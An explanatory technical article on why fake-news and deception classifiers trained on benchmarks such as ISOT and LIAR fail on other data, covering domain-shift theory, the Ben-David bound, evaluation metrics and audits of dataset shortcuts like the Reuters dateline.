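# Why fake-news classifiers fail outside their training data: domain shift in deception detection

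## What the classifiers are trained on and what domain shift means

Fake-news detection is the task of deciding, usually from the text alone, whether a news article, social-media post or short claim is fake. Researchers mostly treat it as a classification problem. They collect texts already labelled fake or real, train a program on most of them, and count how often it labels the rest correctly. Fake-news detection belongs to the older and wider field of deception detection, which also covers invented product reviews and lies told in experiments.

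Scores on these tests are often very high. Researchers routinely report F1 scores (a measure of correctness from 0 to 1, defined below) above 0.98 on ISOT, a collection of about 45,000 articles that many studies reuse. But in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran three ISOT-trained classifiers on LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements, and none did better than always giving the more common label.

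Researchers attribute such a drop to domain shift, which is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data people use it on. A domain is a body of text with its own mix of topic, genre, source, period and labelling rules. Two domains may differ in their texts, their share of fake items, or what they count as "fake". A common explanation for the failures is that classifiers are trained on "canonical" data, meaning text that a research field treats as the standard case.

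### From labelled text to a score

The simplest classifiers use word counts. They represent each text as a list of numbers, one per word or word pair, using a weighting called TF-IDF that gives higher values to terms that are frequent in that text and rare in the collection. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the text is fake. A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT is a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of unlabelled text. Further training on labelled examples adjusts its weights to separate fake texts from real ones. A prompted language model is not trained further on labelled examples. The user gives it the text with a written instruction, which includes either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and reads the label from the reply.

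Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, ran twelve methods from these and related families on ten datasets. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, performed best overall when tested on held-out items from the dataset it was trained on, but the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. On ISOT, logistic regression over word counts reached an F1 of 0.99 and DeBERTa 1.00. On LIAR-PLUS, a version of LIAR, they scored 0.56 and 0.63.

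None of these procedures involves checking facts. A classifier learns to rely on whatever features of the text predict the label, so what it detects depends on how people assigned the labels.

### What "fake" can mean

Fake-news datasets have labeled at least three different properties. One is falsehood, regardless of what the speaker believed. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset assembled from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. One entry is Donald Trump's remark that gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and gave the remark its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire".

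A deceptive statement is one that its author does not believe. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review as if they had been guests. The reviews are deceptive because the writers were only posing as guests. Their praise may still be accurate, because the hotels were the twenty most popular in Chicago on TripAdvisor and the genuine reviews in the dataset also all gave five stars.

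Falsehood and deception can each occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. LIAR includes the false claim that newly elected Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps. More than 115,000 social-media users passed on the story, which PolitiFact traced to a satirical website, without realizing it was a joke.

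Other datasets label the publisher and give all its articles the same label. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) used this method to label 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run database of news outlets. An article from 911Truth, which is in the conspiracy category, counts as unreliable whatever it reports. Verhoeven and colleagues accept the resulting labeling errors because checking millions of articles individually is impractical. They assume only that articles from reliable publishers tend to be more accurate, and they note that unreliable outlets may mix in sound stories to look trustworthy.

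A dataset can define one of these properties and label another. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) defines fake news as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive. Its labels come from fact-checkers' verdicts, which establish that a story is false but not whether anyone meant to deceive. So a classifier may do well at one kind of detection and badly at another even if its training method is sound. For example, a program that is useless on politicians' speeches could still be a good filter for disreputable websites.

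### Where the "canonical data" argument comes from

The argument began outside deception detection, when Plank (2016) asked in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* why natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, treats newspaper prose as normal and everything else as a deviation. Plank attributes this mostly to historical accident. In the late 1980s the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with grammatical annotation, gave researchers a shared dataset just as they were turning to statistical methods, and newswire became the benchmark for many tasks. Journalists do write carefully and follow a codified norm, but Plank suggests that if the field had started in the 2010s, social media might have become the standard and the clipped grammar of headlines the "bad language".

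The practical cost appears when a program trained on newswire meets other text. Plank demonstrated it with part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word as noun, verb and so on. Plank trained two taggers on *Wall Street Journal* articles, an older statistical model and a neural network, and ran them on text of other kinds. The best version of the neural tagger gave these results:

| Test text | Words tagged correctly | Words absent from the training text |
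|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 97.85% | 20% |
| Emails | 92.20% | 29% |
| Answers from question websites | 91.93% | 27% |
| Twitter, one sample | 92.26% | 28% |
| Twitter, another sample | 67.16% | 52% |
| Reviews by writers over 45 | 87.70% | 22% |
| Reviews by writers under 35 | 86.53% | 20% |

The tagger's scores on the two Twitter samples differ by 25 points. It handles the easier sample much like email, while in the harder one half the words are new to it and the grammatical sequences are unusual. "Twitter" is therefore a poor label for a domain, because tweets can differ from each other as much as they do from newspaper text. Plank prefers to think of domains as regions in a "variety space" with many dimensions, most of them unknown.

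Unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Across all the test sets, which also included three foreign languages, accuracy fell as the share of unknown words rose (a correlation of −0.70). When Plank left out the foreign languages and the harder Twitter sample, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Reviews by younger writers contained no more unknown words than the newspaper test articles, but the tagger still did 11 points worse on the reviews.

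Plank's experiment shows that a tagger trained on newswire loses accuracy on other kinds of text. It doesn't show that newswire is worse training data than other text, because it didn't test the reverse, such as training on tweets and testing on newspapers. Plank also doesn't think a neutral corpus exists that could replace the *Journal*. In Plank's view, all data are biased in some way, so it is sensible to know the biases and train on many varieties at once. Blaming canonical data can therefore mean that polished, edited text is a bad basis for training, or that any single narrow source is. Plank's results fit the second reading at least as well as the first.

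Another important difference between tagging and fake-news detection is that a tagger's task stays the same when the text changes, since a noun is still a noun on Twitter. The task itself may change between two fake-news datasets, from spotting falsehoods to spotting disreputable publishers, and training on more varied text would not fully fix that, however varied the text is.

### The canon in fake-news research

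Fake-news studies typically reuse the same small set of public datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list twelve earlier experimental comparisons, from 2018 to 2025. None used more than four datasets, five used only one, and ten never tested a classifier outside the domain of its training data.

Fake-news classifiers are often trained on LIAR, ISOT or article collections labeled with PolitiFact's verdicts. LIAR contains 12,836 short statements, averaging about 18 words, which PolitiFact's editors rated on a six-step scale from "Pants on Fire" to "true". ISOT, from the ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria, contains 21,417 real articles, which according to Verma come from a single newswire, and 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The best known of the PolitiFact article collections is the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, which has 432 fake and 624 real articles along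 with the tweets that spread them.

Newswire, the older standard training text, is still part of the newer standard datasets, since Reuters supplies every example of real news in ISOT. PolitiFact contributed to all three datasets. It rated the statements in LIAR and the articles in FakeNewsNet, and the ISOT lab took its fake articles from sites that PolitiFact listed as unreliable. But a label applies to a sentence in LIAR, an article in FakeNewsNet and a publisher in ISOT.

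### How researchers test for domain shift

An in-domain test trains a classifier on one part of a dataset and scores it on another. For example, Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained on 60% of most datasets, used 20% to tune settings and tested on the last 20%. A high score means that the classifier will probably do well on more text from the same collection, but a useful classifier has to label news from outside collections such as ISOT.

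In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. With ten datasets, they test each trained classifier on the other nine, which gives ninety scores per method. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a paper on fake-news and sarcasm detection that includes Urdu data, recommends that every study report the in-domain F1 minus the F1 on the other dataset. This difference is hard to interpret because topic, genre, source, period and labelling rules all change at once, and in one of the ten datasets the "real" class consists of satire. Dell'Oglio and colleagues say that their design cannot identify which of these changes lowers the scores.

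A leave-one-dataset-out test is closer to what a company with an archive of labelled material would do. The researchers train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat until they have tested on each dataset. However, the training mix can be less varied than it looks. Dell'Oglio and colleagues pooled their datasets at full size, and by their own counts ISOT makes up between 62% and 75% of the texts in any nine-dataset training mix that includes it.

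### F1 and MCC

Most of these studies report F1. It combines precision, the share of real hits among the items that the classifier labels fake, with recall, the share of all fake items that it finds. If TP is the number of fake items it labels fake, FP the number of real items it labels fake, and FN the number of fake items it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The number of real items that it correctly labels real, TN, appears nowhere in the formula. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

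MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for random guessing and −1 when every label is wrong. It can differ greatly from F1, as in this example from Chicco and Jurman (2020), *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, adapted here from patients to news. Suppose a sample has 91 fake articles and 9 real ones, and a classifier labels 90 of the fake articles and all 9 real ones as fake. Then TP = 90, FN = 1, FP = 9 and TN = 0, so F1 is 180/190, or 0.95, while MCC is −0.03. F1 is high because the classifier labels nearly every article as fake and most of the sample is fake.

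The F1 score that counts as close to chance also depends on the mix of fake and real items. On a dataset that is half fake, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.50 for the fake class, and labelling everything fake gives 0.67. On LIAR-PLUS, which has 5,654 fake and 7,130 real statements, labelling everything fake gives 0.61, so a fake-class F1 of around 0.6 there need not reflect any skill.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) credits MCC with a complete correction for chance, but MCC still changes with the class balance. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of fake items and 90% of real items correctly. On a half-fake dataset, its F1 is 0.90 and its MCC is 0.80. If only one item in ten is fake, F1 drops to 0.64 and MCC to 0.62, although the classifier is just as good at recognising each kind of text. Part of any fall between two datasets may therefore come from a change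 in the share of fake items, and readers cannot rule this out unless the comparison reports that share for each dataset.

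## Theory of when a classifier carries over

A cross-dataset test measures how far a classifier's score falls between two particular collections. Learning theory describes the general conditions that must stay the same between the training texts and the new ones for a low error rate to carry over.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its label, fake or real. Statisticians describe a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of drawing a certain text with a certain label. The training data come from p(x, y), and the texts that the classifier meets later come from another distribution, q(x, y). A joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

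p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

The joint distribution of texts x and labels y can be split into p(x)p(y | x) or p(y)p(x | y). In the first split, p(x) is how common each text is, and p(y | x) is how likely a given text is to be fake. In the second, p(y) is the overall share of fakes, and p(x | y) describes what fake and real texts look like. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the standard kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor in a split and keeps the other fixed.

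Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a classifier might be trained on election stories and then used on vaccine stories that the same fact-checkers label by the same standard. A classifier that had learned the right label for every possible text would still label the new stories correctly. Real classifiers learn the labels only approximately, and mostly for the kind of text they were trained on.

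Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, half the texts in a dataset may be fake, while a news app carries the same sorts of fake and real stories but far fewer fakes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is fake then change by the same factor for every text, so anyone who knows the new share of fakes can correct all the predictions. Statisticians can estimate that share from unlabelled texts, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends one method for doing so.

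Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes. In February 2021 Facebook banned the claim that a Chinese lab had created COVID-19, and in May it stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made (Associated Press, 2021). An identical post could therefore break the rules in March and be acceptable in June. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates concept shift the hardest kind of shift, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relationship between text and label.

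Datasets rarely differ in just one of these ways. Moving from ISOT to LIAR, for example, changes the texts, the share of fakes and the meaning of "fake" all at once. Tasche notes that critics think assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how bad the error can get. Call the training domain the source and the new domain the target. Let h be any classifier from some family, such as all linear classifiers over a fixed vocabulary. Leaving out a correction for the limited number of texts, the result is

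target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½D + λ.

The source error is the share of texts that h mislabels in the training domain, which an ordinary in-domain test estimates.

D, the divergence, measures how far apart the source and target texts are for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½D, which lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it requires no labels. Researchers approximate D by training a program to tell source texts from target texts. The better the program does, the further apart the domains are. Researchers have measured distances of this kind between collections of lies.

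λ is the joint error. Of all the classifiers in the family, pick the one whose errors on the two domains have the smallest sum, and that sum is λ. A small λ means that one rule works in both places, whether or not training would find it.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½D higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on the two domains.

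Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the theory with Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They treated λ as negligible because the same words express praise for a book and for a deep fryer. It is much less clear that fake news has a comparable vocabulary. If one dataset labels false remarks by politicians as fake and another labels everything from disreputable websites as fake, there may be no single classifier that does well on both, in which case λ will be large.

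When λ is large, adaptation without target labels fails, because a low source error no longer indicates a good target classifier. Unlabelled texts are not enough to estimate λ, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier. In one setting they worked out, about 3,130 labelled target examples were enough to make any amount of source data useless. So a method that uses only unlabelled target texts deserves trust only where there is some outside reason to believe that λ is small.

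Many such methods try to lower D by making the two domains look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a toy case that this can raise λ. Their source items are points between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Their target items are points between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0. Moving the source points right by 1 and the target points left by 1 makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1, so D falls to 0. But the source label is now 1 above ½, while the target label is 1 below it. Any rule is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two errors always add up to 1 and λ rises from 0 to 1.

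Aligning the training data with new data can also cause errors when the two contain different shares of fakes. Suppose half the training articles are fake but only a tenth of the new ones are, and a method makes the two sets indistinguishable to the classifier. A classifier that is perfect on the training set will then call half the articles in each set fake, and so mislabel at least 40% of the new ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general proof that when label shares differ, better alignment means a worse joint error on the two sets.

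### An invented example: the dateline rule

In this invented example, half the articles in a training set are fake, and 95% of the real articles and 2% of the fake ones open with a news-agency dateline, such as a city followed by "(Reuters)". A rule that labels articles with a dateline real and all others fake gets 95% of the real articles and 98% of the fake ones right, which is 96.5% overall. In a new set, also half fake, 20% of real and 15% of fake articles have a dateline. The same rule now gets 20% of the real articles and 85% of the fake ones right, which is 52.5% overall, because datelines are almost as common in fake articles as in real ones. Auditors have measured similar shortcuts in actual datasets.

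The bound can be calculated for the family of classifiers that look only at the dateline. The dateline rule has a source error of 0.035. Datelines appear on 48.5% of the training articles and 17.5% of the new ones, so ½D is the difference, 0.31. No rule in the family has a lower combined error on the two sets than the dateline rule, so λ is that rule's combined error, 0.035 + 0.475 = 0.51. The three terms add up to a bound of 0.855, while the rule's true error on the new articles is 0.475.

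The kind of shift depends partly on what information the classifier uses. For a classifier that sees only the dateline, this is concept shift, because an article with a dateline had a 98% chance of being real in the training set and has a 57% chance in the new one. If the classifier reads the whole article, it may be plain covariate shift, with any given article having the same label in either set.

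The second invented feature is whether an article names a source whom a reader could contact. In both sets, 90% of real articles and 10% of fake ones do. We assume that this feature is independent of the dateline within each class, and that the family contains rules using either feature alone.

| Rule | Error in the training set | ½D | λ | Bound on the new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
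| Dateline means real | 0.035 | 0.352 | 0.20 | 0.587 | 0.475 |
| Named source means real | 0.10 | 0.352 | 0.20 | 0.652 | 0.10 |

λ is now small, since the named-source rule works everywhere. Training still picks the dateline rule, which makes fewer mistakes on the training set. The bound prefers it too, although it does almost five times worse on the new articles. D and λ belong to the family and the two domains, so they are the same for every classifier in the family, and the bound can rank classifiers only by their training-domain error.

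### How loose the ceiling is

The bound is only an upper limit on a classifier's error in the new domain. The classifier may lose no accuracy even when the bound is high, as with the named-source rule, so the bound cannot be used to predict how many points it will lose. The bound is also uninformative when it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. Ben-David and colleagues used 1,600 words and word pairs and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product. With those figures, their formula's correction for sample size alone comes to about 9. They left the correction out and warned that their plotted curves were not "numerical proxies for the true error". The curves still had the right shape, and error was higher for more distant product types.

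Later bounds have the same problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 of them and found that 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels. They adapted four bounds to neural networks and computed them on digit images and chest X-rays, in conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 1 until part of the training data was used to tighten them. Breitholtz and Johansson also point out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift, which many of these results assume.

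Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace part of the looseness to texts that could occur in one domain but never in the other. A text that never occurs in the source domain has no definite source label, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. They instead pair each source item with nearby target items and compare the labels within each pair, which gives a quantity that researchers can estimate. Their method needs labelled data from both domains, and they tested it on enzymes and images rather than news.

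### What the wording leaves open

The bound assumes that a classifier could in principle learn to predict a text's label, which is doubtful when the label is truth. Whether a statement is true depends on the state of the world as well as the text, and a text-only classifier has only the text as input. If a sentence circulates equally often while it is true and while it is false, no text-only classifier can be right about it more than half the time, whatever its training data. If the world changes after training, p(y | x) can change too, which is concept shift.

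The truth of a claim often changes over time. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) gives the example "Britain has control over fifty-six colonial countries", which is out of date. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), annotators reviewed 304,671 edited Wikipedia sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. One edit changed the claim that Toyota had sold more than five million Prius cars from refuted to supported.

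Sometimes a claim's label changes because the evidence has changed, even though the truth of the claim has not. PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a lab. Eight months later, in May 2021, the editors withdrew the article from their database and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

Supplying evidence with the claim makes the task solvable in principle, though a classifier may still rely on the wording. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned a language model on claims containing numbers, each paired with evidence. The model classified 95.8% of the original true claims correctly, but fewer than 9% when the numbers were changed or blanked out to make the claims false. Adding altered claims to the training data raised its accuracy on such claims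 to 97.7%.

Defenders of text-only detection can reply that style helps identify who wrote a text, and that some writers are much less reliable than others. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) describes the approach as modelling how faking appears in text instead of checking facts. The reply is partly right, because a classifier that recognises the house style of a hoax site will flag its next hoax without any knowledge of the subject.

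Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that a detector that was good at recognizing machine-written text was much worse at recognizing false text when honest and dishonest users wrote with the same program. The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human-written article with high accuracy, but it scored 71% at separating true machine-written sentences from false ones. In another experiment, they made *New York Times* articles false by removing one "not" or "no" and adding another elsewhere, and the detector scored 53%.

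A classifier that detects falsehood through style carries over to a new domain only if style still indicates the source there and the source still indicates falsehood. Both links depend on who is publishing what, so either can change while the language stays the same. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, conclude that methods relying on surface patterns will miss well-presented misinformation.

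### Plank's variety space

The comparisons between two domains so far assume that it is clear what a domain is. Plank treats domains as regions in a variety space, where a dataset is a sample from P(X, Y | V). V stands for all the hidden factors that shaped the dataset, including language, topic, genre, medium and purpose, and the writers' age, gender and personality. The regions have fuzzy edges, and some texts are more typical of a region than others.

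In these terms, any move from one dataset to another changes V, and covariate, label and concept shift are the forms that change takes in the probabilities. Plank objects that most adaptation methods assume the user knows the target domain in advance, whereas in practice programs need to cope with unknown domains.

The theory gives little support to the idea that edited newswire is especially bad training material. D and λ stay the same when source and target are swapped, so the bound adds the same amount to the source error whether a classifier moves from newswire to tweets or from tweets to newswire. The theory better supports mixing sources. Ben-David and colleagues proved a version of the bound for several training domains, in which a weighted mixture can lie closer to the target than any single domain in it. This supports mixing only if one classifier does well on both the mixture and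 the target.

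## Audits of the datasets

Whether a single classifier can do well on several datasets depends on what they contain. Researchers have audited datasets by tracing where the texts in each class came from and counting which features occur with each label.

### Claim, article and publisher labels

Verhoeven and colleagues surveyed existing misinformation datasets and sorted them by the unit each label applies to. Labeling smaller units gives more accurate labels but covers far less text for the same effort.

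| Unit | Example | Size | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | LIAR | 12,836 statements | Many claims make little sense without their context |
| Article | FA-KES, on the war in Syria | 804 articles | Slow to label, and one verdict covers many statements |
| Publisher | The collection by Verhoeven and colleagues | 4.2 million articles | The label is wrong for some of the articles |

A fact-checker's verdict on a claim is the most careful kind of label, but the claim alone may not contain enough to support it. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets and asked eight annotators whether anyone could establish the truth of each of 1,230 claims from 29 of them. One claim that failed was that COVID-19 cases were rising only because testing was, with no place or date given. Every annotator thought at least half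 of the claims were impossible to assess without a web search. Even with a search, more than a quarter of the claims were impossible to assess in 24 of the 29 datasets, including LIAR. These figures are rough, since two annotators agreed only 77% of the time. Four of the other five datasets take their claims from Wikipedia or from questions with known answers, so the most checkable claims are also the least like the ones people argue about.

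An article gets a single label, even though it may contain many accurate statements and one lie. Some dataset builders save work by fact-checking one claim and applying the verdict to the whole article. Verhoeven and colleagues found several such cases, including the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet.

Publisher labels are easy to collect and fairly dependable as ratings of the publishers themselves, since experts mostly agree on which outlets are unreliable. The errors come from giving every article its publisher's label. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give an example from the *Daily Mail*, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low for factual reporting. In September 2018 the newspaper accurately reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The BBC published a similar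 report the same day, but a publisher-level dataset would label the *Daily Mail* article unreliable.

### Real and fake items from different sources

Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, so a dataset built from their archives has few true items. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, dataset builders often fill the gap with articles from a few mainstream publishers. The label then coincides with the text's source, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the source.

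In the Indian Fake News Dataset, the true items come from newspapers and the false ones from fact-checkers' columns, and some words appear almost only in false items. Thibault and colleagues counted 9,384 occurrences of the word "fact", of which 9,367 were in false items, as were 98% of the occurrences of "viral". Presumably fact-checkers use both words in their headlines.

To look for such patterns on a larger scale, Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding words like "the". They scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real items, where guessing gives about 50%. They flagged 12 of the 34 datasets for which they report scores. The classifier scored 82% on the Indian dataset, 92% on both ISOT and a Bangla news collection, and 40% on LIAR, which is worse than guessing.

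Many of LIAR's claims are impossible to check as written, though the dataset has no obvious giveaway words. ISOT's articles are long enough to check, but forty words are nearly enough to separate the classes. Low scores on LIAR and high scores on ISOT are therefore both weak evidence of how well a program can judge truth.

### ISOT in detail

Verma found the string "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the real articles in ISOT and 0.04% of the fake ones. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which proposes a new detection method, had already noted that texts opening with the agency's name were always real, and removed the source from every text. But it described the subject field attached to each article as useless for telling the classes apart. Real articles have only two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake articles have six others. Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone, and it scored an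 F1 of 1.000.

Classifiers can also infer labels from publication dates and duplicate articles. Thibault and colleagues got a macro F1 of 88% using only the publication date, and Verma counted 2,926 fake articles dated outside the period covered by the real ones. About 6,000 fake articles repeat the text of another. When Verma made the usual random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

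Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 of a logistic regression over word counts fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, and the classifier still scored 0.926. With those words restored, the classifier reached 0.933 after training on just 543 articles.

The words with the largest weights show why. On the real side they include "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", which are newswire habits. On the fake side they include "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from web publishing. *Interpretable Fake News Detection with Topic and Deep Variational Models* (2022) notes that ISOT's fake items also keep their original punctuation and grammar mistakes, but Verma's word-count classifier scored 0.981 without using punctuation. Word frequencies alone therefore do separate the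 classes well, although this isn't visible in a plot of each class's most common words, from which the 2022 paper concluded that they did not.

No publisher in ISOT appears under both labels. A classifier that learned to recognise publishers would therefore score as well on ISOT as one that learned to recognise true articles, and training favours whichever rule is easier to learn. Reuters articles would be harmless training data if the fake articles had come from the same mix of outlets as the real ones, so ISOT is better evidence of the problems caused by confounding publisher with label than of any problem with polished text.

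Verma also tested the classifiers on new subjects. The training set contained Reuters politics stories and three of the fake-news subjects, and the test set contained Reuters world news and the other three. This lowered the share of fakes from 46% to 12%, so Verma also resampled the test set to restore the original share. After resampling, the best word-count classifier scored 0.943, down from 0.991, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.689, down from 0.999. DistilBERT had outscored the word-count classifier in the ordinary in-domain test and scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so its in-domain scores did not predict this drop.

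This test is still mild, because Reuters wrote the real articles on both sides of the split. It also changes more than topic, since the subject field partly records which section of which site an article came from. Splitting the articles by date instead made almost no difference, probably because the publishers' house styles were stable over the period.

### Few publishers

Most datasets with publisher labels contain many articles from each outlet, and a random split puts articles from the same outlet in both training and test sets. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap on the 2018 edition of NELA, a collection of articles taken directly from news sites. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, on a balanced set in which random guessing scores 50%.

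| Input and classifier | Random split | No outlet in both sets | Random split, labels shuffled among outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, logistic regression | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Title, RoBERTa | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| Title and article, RoBERTa | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues randomly reassigned the reliability labels among the outlets, so a classifier could score well only by recognising the outlet and remembering its label. RoBERTa did this almost as well as it learned the real labels.

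Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifiers were memorising outlets instead of learning to detect fake news. The result with shuffled labels shows only that RoBERTa can memorise outlets. The drop in accuracy from 96.9% to 80.4% on new outlets is better evidence that it does. But 80.4% is still far above guessing, possibly because some new outlets resembled those in the training data. Across five different splits, accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, and RoBERTa did best on the outlets most similar to training outlets with the same label. It may therefore miss a new hoax site that looks like a local newspaper.

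### Few events

A dataset can also cover too few stories. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) examines three collections of tweets, Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. The datasets' builders gave all the tweets about an event the same label. Many of these tweets are nearly identical, so a random split lets a classifier match a test tweet to its near-copy in the training set. Wu and Hooi propose putting all the tweets about an event in either the training set or the test set.

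A tweet's posting time can also reveal which event it is about. The first digits of a tweet's ID number depend on when it was posted. Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first three digits, and it reached a macro F1 of 86% on Twitter15 and 96% on Twitter16. Classifiers using only time information scored above 70% on seven of the 19 datasets with usable dates or IDs. Most datasets have no dates, so nobody can run this check on them.

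TruthSeeker2023 has 180,000 labelled tweets, collected by searching Twitter for keywords from only 1,400 claims, or roughly 130 tweets per claim. All 2,584 tweets that mention "Harris" are labelled false, as are 10,620 of the 10,664 that mention "Biden", while 63% of those that mention "Trump" are labelled true. A moderation tool trained on this dataset could flag posts for naming a particular politician.

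### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers are few and their work is slow, so they pick claims that are popular and possible to check. Opinion and speculation, which make up a sizeable part of what people post, are mostly left out, and few of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues surveyed come with any discussion of how to handle them. The selection also skews the labels. In FakeCovid, which draws on 92 fact-checking websites, 94% of items are labelled false and less than 1% true.

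The way articles are selected can also affect a dataset's vocabulary. Part of FakeNewsNet comes from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity gossip. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FakeNewsNet titles, and the words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". This classifier was about 78% accurate, compared with 81% for a BERT-based model that also used the article text.

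Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison as a quick test for any dataset. If a simple word-count model performs almost as well as a much stronger one, and its most important words make no sense as evidence, the dataset is probably biased. Tabloids may really invent more stories about Brad Pitt than about award ceremonies, so the correlation may not be an accident of how the data were collected. It would still be useless for news about people GossipCop did not cover.

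### Conflicting definitions

Datasets' definitions of "fake" differ most clearly in how they treat satire. Two of the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used, FakeVsSatire and a collection of political news known as Horne, count satire as real. Verhoeven and colleagues count satirical publishers as unreliable, along with conspiracy sites. The same satirical article could therefore be labeled real in one dataset and unreliable in another.

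Satire does not seem to explain much of the failure across datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated one of their analyses without the datasets that contain satire, and their main conclusions held. Labels also differ across datasets in other ways. PHEME separates rumours from non-rumours, and FakeHealth uses a lack of credible support as a proxy for falsehood. Such differences can make λ in the Ben-David bound large.

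### Whether classifiers use the shortcuts

A classifier does not necessarily use every feature that predicts the label in its training data. Zhou and colleagues found one such shortcut that their models apparently did not use. In two days of October 2018, more than 60 outlets in NELA published over 100 articles about the trade accord between the US, Canada and Mexico. A classifier could in principle learn to associate such a story with a label and apply that label to later articles about it. But when Zhou and colleagues trained models on 2018 articles and tested them on each month of 2019, accuracy did not clearly fall as the gap grew.

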